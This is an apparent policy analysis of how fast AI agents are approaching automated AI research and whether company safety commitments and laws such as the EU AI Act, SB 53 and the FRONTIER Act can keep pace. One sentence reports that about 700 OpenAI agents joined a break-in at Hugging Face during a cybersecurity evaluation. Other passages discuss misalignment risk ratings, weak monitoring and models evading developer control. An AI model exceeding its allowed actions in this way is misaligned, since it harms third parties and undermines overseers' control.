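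The speed of improvement is also evidence against a widening gap. By the same conversion, the best agent's horizon on freelance projects grew about fiftyfold in just over a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown about elevenfold. The starting score of 2.5 per cent exaggerates the growth somewhat, because so few successes are a poor basis for a curve and some early failures may have come from trouble with file formats and design software, which companies can fix quickly. Fable 5.2's lead suggests that Anthropic's newest model is ahead at realistic work, but Opus 5.5 only matched Astra.

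*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments, which many people expected to be among the last human advantages. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models matched the best human attempts less than four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

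One model beats experts at choosing experiments but designs evaluations that METR's staff wouldn't use, probably because the two tasks have different goals. In *TasteVal*, better choices of experiments reduce the computing power used. Designing a new evaluation includes deciding what is worth measuring, and even a design that runs perfectly may not give METR any information it needs. *TasteVal* is therefore good evidence that models can search efficiently towards a fixed goal, but weaker evidence that they can set one, which is also part of the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs.

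### METR's trial with software developers

The gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in real work first attracted wide attention in 2025, when METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

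The trial used models from early 2025, so it no longer shows what current AI can do. METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that AI sped developers up, with a coding uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. The trial still gives a reason to discount the much larger speed-ups that staff at AI companies now report, because developers who were slower with AI felt faster. Both studies measured people working with AI, so neither shows what an agent can finish alone.

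### Why ordinary work is harder

Evaluators need tasks that a program can grade, so, as Naam points out, their suites contain clear-cut tasks and few messy ones. Companies need the same kind of tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the type of work that suites contain. This training could improve agents' suite scores considerably, with less effect on their other work.

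But automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation. Engineers can test serving code for speed and correctness, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of requests to write it. Agents did well at making code run faster on RE-Bench, where the task was a small, separate problem. Serving code has to fit into a large system that other people are changing, and some of its requirements may be known only to a colleague.

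That points to complete instructions as a second cause. A suite task includes everything the agent needs, whereas a researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment less noisy without saying which noise matters or what the team has already tried. A human colleague would know or ask. An agent that asks no longer counts as unaided in OpenAI's data, and one that guesses may do good work on the wrong problem.

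Feedback can also be slow. A model's code for a programming exercise can be tested within minutes. If it takes three months to find out whether a research direction works, a company gets four rounds of feedback a year, and each round requires real experiments. The company can test many directions at once, but that takes a lot of computing power, and it may still be unclear what each result shows. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

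The reliability that a job requires depends on how easily someone can catch a mistake. Suppose a task would take a researcher *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes *r* hours. If the check catches every failure, delegation saves time on average when:

*p* · *T* > *r*

For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46 per cent, delegation saves time as long as *r* is below 83 minutes. At 25 per cent, the limit is 45 minutes. Researchers can therefore value agents that fail more often than they succeed. But without a person to check each step, a project of ten linked tasks succeeds 11 per cent of the time if each task has an 80 per cent chance of success, and 82 per cent of the time if each has a 98 per cent chance. OpenAI's researchers are still involved in the work, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run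 checks*, quotes the company as calling humans "still central to AI development".

### Dates on the scale of real work

At the pace of late 2026, agents would reach a one-month horizon on METR's suite in about July 2027. They would reach it later on OpenAI's internal tasks, where going from 2.2 hours to 167 takes 6.2 doublings. At one doubling every five months, the pace between March and October, they would get there in May 2029. At METR's pace of one every 3.6 months, they would get there around the end of August 2028. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is earlier than both dates, though that system would still work under human supervision. These projections assume a steady pace, and the dates would come sooner if AI speeds up research across the industry as METR thinks it has at Anthropic.

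The range is far wider for an 80% horizon of a month. If every request in OpenAI's data was possible, agents would take about 14 years to reach it at the slow growth rate seen since March. If 30% of the requests were impossible, agents would reach it on the remaining tasks in about two and a half years. OpenAI could narrow that range by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks from the same instructions and counting how many they could finish.

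## Company rules triggered by measured capability

Forecasts of when AI will take over research work range from early 2027 to about 2040, depending on the method and the milestone. A company that scheduled its safeguards by date could easily introduce them years too early or too late. In an if-then commitment, a company instead promises to apply a named safeguard once it measures a named capability.

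### A promise without a date

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would write down in advance which test results would show that its current protections were inadequate, which protections it would need next and how it would look for warning signs. It would also commit to pausing training or release if those results came before the new protections were ready. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy the same month.

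Holden Karnofsky developed the argument in essays for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, before he joined Anthropic. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't get that help from it, and delay its release if necessary.

People who expect a dangerous model in 2027 and people who expect one in 2045 can both accept a company's promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a measured capability. The safeguards apply as early as 2027 if such a model arrives then, and people give up almost nothing before it arrives. But the company has to notice when a model reaches that capability and have enough time left to respond, and both proved difficult in 2026.

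### Three sets of thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026. The security levels come from a five-step scale by the research institute RAND.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
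| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 |
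| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Security level 4 |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of AI | Published risk assessment, with no automatic pause |

The same speed-up would have different consequences at each company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. At Google DeepMind, a speed-up of that size would probably count as substantial and call for better security. Under OpenAI's framework, it would be well past the "High" threshold, because doubling the pace of progress takes far more help than one assistant per researcher. It would still be far below the fivefold speed at which development must stop.

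OpenAI's researchers may be close to the "High" level, which is reached when each person's agents do the work of one full engineer. Their survey answers imply an uplift of 1.7, meaning that each person's agents do about two-thirds of a colleague's work. Google DeepMind reported in February that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below its alert threshold for automating research.

### How Anthropic crossed its threshold

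Cotra breaks Anthropic's threshold into two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause of this faster progress must plausibly be AI doing research work, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's estimate alone couldn't establish whether the first condition had been met. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a central figure of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. But the wording allows expected progress to count and requires only a plausible link to AI. If it had required proof of a doubling, a company could have maintained for months that the condition was not yet met. On 6 November Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

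Anthropic agreed four days later. In an early November version of its stock-market prospectus, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the next version, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Its reasons were the abilities it expected its future models to have and how fast its research was advancing in general, not the performance of its current models.

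The day before, in the safety document (or "system card") released with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, a forecast triggered Anthropic's most important if-then commitment, even though such commitments were meant to keep companies from having to rely on forecasts.

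Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company's first policies were stricter and required a model that passed a capability threshold to have the corresponding safeguards. The summary *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these requirements as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Anthropic changed the structure in February 2026 with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

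The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of safety goals and rules for regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework", a type of document that some laws now require companies to publish. Calvin criticises it too, because it has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

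Anthropic has also been rewriting the policy more often. The first version lasted 13 months, but the company went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in four and a half months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A commitment is weaker if the company can rewrite it as its models approach the threshold, although there are good reasons to revise a threshold that no longer identifies the danger.

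### When the tests run out

Anthropic's earlier threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The company tested for this with suites of research-engineering tasks that were easier than the job itself. A model that failed them couldn't do the job, but passing them didn't prove that a model could. High scores therefore removed the evidence that a model was below the threshold without triggering the commitment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of these suites.

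Anthropic then relied on its staff's judgment. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. A sample that small could produce a unanimous "no" even if about one in six employees overall thought "yes".

Anthropic used the survey in its February risk report to help argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

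With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, namely its own evaluation results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release the next model.

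METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself, and that this could be dangerous too. A threshold based on the pace of progress, like Anthropic's current one, covers that case. But it is slow to show a change, because the company needs several months of data to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had also saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further gains, according to a security blogger's guide to the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The guide adds that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

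METR checked the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

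This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reasoning behind the rating matters more for the future than the rating itself. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough harm, a "low" rating will become outdated as they improve, so someone has to keep checking it.

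Anthropic is also working on measures that are harder to saturate. Kaplan's December post on measuring capabilities for pacing discusses pretraining loss, which has no pass mark and which a company can calculate for each new model without asking its staff. But a limit based on loss alone would miss progress from reinforcement learning, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o3.

### How early a trigger has to be

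Even a company with perfect tests could respond too late, because evaluations and safeguards take time. METR's review of the automated-research section covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out 113 days later, on 5 November. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks the best models can do doubles about every 110 days. At that rate, the best models could do tasks about twice as long by the time outsiders could read that the July models were probably safe.

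Suppose a safeguard must be ready when the time horizon reaches *H* hours, and the company needs *L* months to prepare it. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the company has to start when the horizon reaches:

*h* = *H* / 2^(*L* / *D*)

For a safeguard that must be ready at a one-month horizon (167 hours), the formula gives these starting points:

| Months needed to prepare | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
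|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 hours | 94 hours |
| 6 | 92 hours | 53 hours |
| 9 | 68 hours | 30 hours |
| 12 | 51 hours | 17 hours |

In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about 40 hours. A company that needs nine months to prepare should already have started if the faster doubling time is right, but could still wait if the slower one is. So the company has to forecast, but only as far ahead as its preparations take, which is much easier than predicting an arrival date several years away.

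A trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate of 12 hours. A company that wanted to be safe even if the upper end was right would have to divide its trigger by 5.5, which adds almost nine months of warning at the faster pace. A trigger that cautious would usually go off too early, and a company with competitors close behind has little reason to accept it.

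Some policies include a margin. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. At the November pace, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months. For the same purpose, Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the capability that would require the safeguard.

### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a different response to the shortage of time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He wanted companies to bring in outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and he wanted democratic governments to help industry govern the pace. He also wanted the United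 States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted to better protect its model weights, the files someone would need to steal a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

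Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI wants to pace development.

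The training delay reverses the usual order of an if-then commitment. Anthropic held back the training run because the safeguards weren't ready, rather than waiting for a model to show a dangerous capability. The safeguards should therefore be in place before there is a model to test, which largely avoids the problem of lead time. But Anthropic chose the standard itself and will also judge in January whether it has met it.

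The 14-day wait is meant to slow the feedback that occurs when companies use new models to develop their successors. This feedback speeds up progress, so forecasts that assume a steady pace give dates that are too late. A company can normally put a new model to work on its successor immediately, so a wait makes each round of improvement take longer. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. He says the aim is to prevent "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

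### Six weeks of delay, two or three days later

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
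| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first estimate is so small because it assumes that all other research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still improve their algorithms, run smaller experiments and train existing models further. The large run benefits from that work when it starts, so the company makes up nearly all the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even if the true figure were a week, postponing the run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only one.

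The wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. A two-week wait can postpone a later milestone by four weeks, since more than one generation of models comes before it. These are high estimates, however. Lifland assumes that the longer wait covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Anthropic's experiment applies to new frontier models. If the company kept using slightly better versions of its existing models, the effect would be smaller. The estimates are also medians of very wide distributions. They come from the same model of AI progress in which a speed-up as large as METR's had less than a 4 per cent chance.

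*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong discussion post, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors. Lifland's two or three days measure how much later the danger arrives, which can be very little even when the delay sets a company back a lot.

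In the same discussion, RogerDearnaley replies that Anthropic announced more than a delay, since it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Lifland's estimate of the pretraining delay doesn't include the effect of this move. Having fewer people on capabilities would lengthen the delay, and more work on alignment could make the next model safer even if it came no later. Better protection of the weights would also be useful whatever the date.

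Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Lifland concludes that such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

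Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what should trigger a restriction. Amodei would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power because he thinks it is better than trusting the companies, but he expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance by counting chips and the hours they run, without having to establish what a model can do.

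## Laws that take effect on fixed dates

Legislators have mostly chosen triggers that an official can check without knowing what a model can do, such as the computing power used to train it, the developer's revenue or the date. The table covers the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill before the US Congress. The last column shows how many times the time horizon would double between each measure's proposal and its start date, at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months.

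| Law or bill | Proposed | Passed or signed | Applies from | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 | 7.4 |
| EU AI Act: fines for model developers | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 64 | 9.1 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | June 2024, postponed July 2026 | December 2027 | 80 | 11.4 |
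| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024, postponed July 2026 | August 2028 | 88 | 12.6 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed | Main duties a year after enactment | At least 17 | At least 2.4 |

### Fifty-two months in doublings

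If horizons double every *D* months, they double *L* / *D* times in the *L* months a rule takes to come into force. The EU's model duties took 52 months, which at the seven-month rate gives 7.4 doublings, or growth of about 170 times. The real growth was probably greater. Doubling every seven months from GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019 gives a horizon of about 26 seconds in April 2021, when the 52 months began. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties took effect, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, more than 300 times as long.

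The result depends heavily on when the count starts. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, and counting from the Parliament's version of June 2023 gives only 26 months, or 3.7 doublings. SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers, and its sponsor added the main safety duties six months before they took effect. But it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 gives 23 months.

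The calculation also leaves out what companies do before a law takes effect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks before any of these laws required one. Nor does a law go out of date with every doubling, because a duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to a model whether it can do two-minute tasks or two-hour ones. The number of doublings therefore shows how much ability developers could add before the duty bound them. It is little help in judging whether the duty will still make sense when it takes effect, except where legislators have written a fixed number into the text.

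At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, there are 3.3 doublings even in California's 12 months, as many as there were in 23 months at the old pace. A legislature therefore has to work about twice as fast as before just to keep up.

### Europe's duties for models

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models get better. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission can change as algorithms and chips improve.

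When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). These include the model's size, data and training computation, as well as its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The AI Act is the only law in the table under which measured autonomy can itself bring a model under the rules.

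Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission offers a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply, and the code lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The code gives developers less legal certainty than a technical standard would. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption that a company has complied. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

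The model duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) delayed the article on fines by a year. During that year, a developer could break the rules without risking a fine, and horizons would have grown about sevenfold if they doubled every 131 days. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. A model developer now risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

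### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Among other things, the maker has to design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. An agent that rejects job applicants comes under these duties whatever its time horizon, while an agent that does AI research inside a company does not, however capable it is.

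In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these duties until it had confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, with a latest possible start date. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. As the National Law Review explains, the duties for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery were delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. The dates did not change for the model duties, which matter most for autonomous capability.

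The law firm Garrigues writes in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that the change came "at the very last minute". The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies had to prepare for that deadline without knowing whether it would hold. Postponing the duties took eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act.

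The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the official reasons. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were all late, and together these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

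This is a good reason not to fine a small manufacturer that has nobody to check its product, but a weaker reason to delay every duty, since a company can keep records or let a person overrule the system without a European standard for doing so. People rejected by hiring or credit software before December 2027 will have less protection than the original Act would have given them, although the regulation describes its simplifications as leaving the level of protection unchanged.

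Supporters of the change also cited Europe's competitiveness, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that it did too little for that aim. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only gained time. If she is right, companies will face the same burden in December 2027, and legislators will again be under pressure to postpone it.

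### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

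The duty in SB 53 most relevant to autonomous research agents covers a developer's internal use of models, including models it may never release. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. A company can use a new model for AI research long before releasing it, so a law that applied only from release would miss that period. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days. But SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model, whatever the summaries report.

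The RAISE Act imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signature, in March 2026. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the start moved to January 2027.

Neither state's thresholds change automatically as models improve. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

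By METR's count, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The break-in happened weeks before the EU could fine model developers and nearly six months before the RAISE Act's start date. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

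### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors, would give the federal government the power that California and New York left out. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

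The bill also uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That matters because much of the recent progress in agents came from reinforcement learning. Two further thresholds depend on money, over a period of three years:

- A **large** developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and report every three months on the risks of using its models internally.
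- A **very large** developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether the framework is good enough. An auditor only checks whether the company follows it.

According to Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, the spending thresholds are meant to spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Another sponsor, Scott Peters, warns in the same announcement that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". Even so, the duties would start slowly. The table shows the latest date for each step if the new Congress passed the same text and the president signed it at the end of January 2027, which is optimistic. It also projects the public frontier horizon, starting from 40 hours in November 2026.

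| Step | Latest date | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders become available | January 2027 | 49 hours | 59 hours |
| Incident reports begin | July 2027 | 88 hours | 190 hours |
| Large developers have frameworks and auditors | January 2028 | 160 hours | 590 hours |
| Very large developers have verifiers | July 2028 | 290 hours | 1,900 hours |

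The last row assumes that the Commerce Department takes its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then licenses a verifier the same day. If the department takes longer, the date will be later, because very large developers have a year from the first licence. The verifier then has up to six months to submit its first report. By July 2028, at the faster pace, agents could do tasks that take a person most of a working year. Nobody has measured horizons close to that long, so the last two figures in the right-hand column are only extrapolations.

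Once verifiers are at work, the bill allows a fairly quick response to new capabilities. A verifier must report within seven days if it finds that its earlier approval is no longer valid, for instance because a model has gained an unexpected ability. The government can demand an extra assessment at any time, and must revoke a verifier's licence if technology has made its methods obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this design, arguing that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible because Congress doesn't have to write detailed technical standards into it.

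The thresholds for coverage are much less flexible, because the government may raise them but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models come to need 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched next year by one that takes about 7 × 10²⁵, which the law would not cover. The bill requires officials to take these gains into account but does not let them widen coverage in response.

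The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. It sets no later start date for this clause, which on a plain reading would apply as soon as the president signed. The federal duty to publish a framework would start up to a year later, and until then large developers might have no legal duty in the United States to keep one. A court might decide that the word "new" exempts laws already in force, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, counts both SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override.

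The sponsors want a single federal law partly for competitive reasons. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Jay Obernolte's June announcement of an earlier version, includes a statement calling for a national standard and saying the alternative would make it harder for American companies to innovate and compete. That argument supports having one set of rules, but it doesn't explain why the state rules should end before the federal ones begin. A sentence making both changes take effect on the same date would close the gap.

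### Anthropic's draft and the standard of proof

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

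The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and also requires the risk to be imminent, which it defines as "present or impending". The main difference is who has to be convinced before a model stops running:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| What the government needs at the start | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A detailed case that persuades the court |
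| When the restriction begins | When the company receives the order | After the court rules for the government |
| The court's role | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a first order normally lapses after 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must decide within 30 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A company could therefore lose weeks of business because of a mistaken order before any court reviewed the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the company would keep that business, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the government prepared its case.

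A higher standard of proof delays action even if the court works quickly, because evidence takes time to gather. Suppose officials start with a probability *p* that a model poses an imminent danger, and each month of investigation doubles the odds. The number of months until the probability reaches *q* is:

months = log₂[ (*q* / (1 − *q*)) / (*p* / (1 − *p*)) ]

Officials who start at 5 per cent confidence reach 20 per cent after 2.2 months, 50 per cent after 4.2 and 90 per cent after 7.4. In this example, a rule that requires near-certainty (90 per cent) takes effect about five months later than one that requires a serious suspicion (20 per cent). At the pace of late 2026, horizons would grow by a factor of 2.7 in that time. Neither bill names a percentage, and real evidence arrives less smoothly.

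The word "imminent" adds to the delay in both bills. A court may well decide that a danger nine months away isn't imminent, even if the developer needs all nine months to secure the model.

Critics made other objections to the draft. Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department would never be able to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules as models improved.

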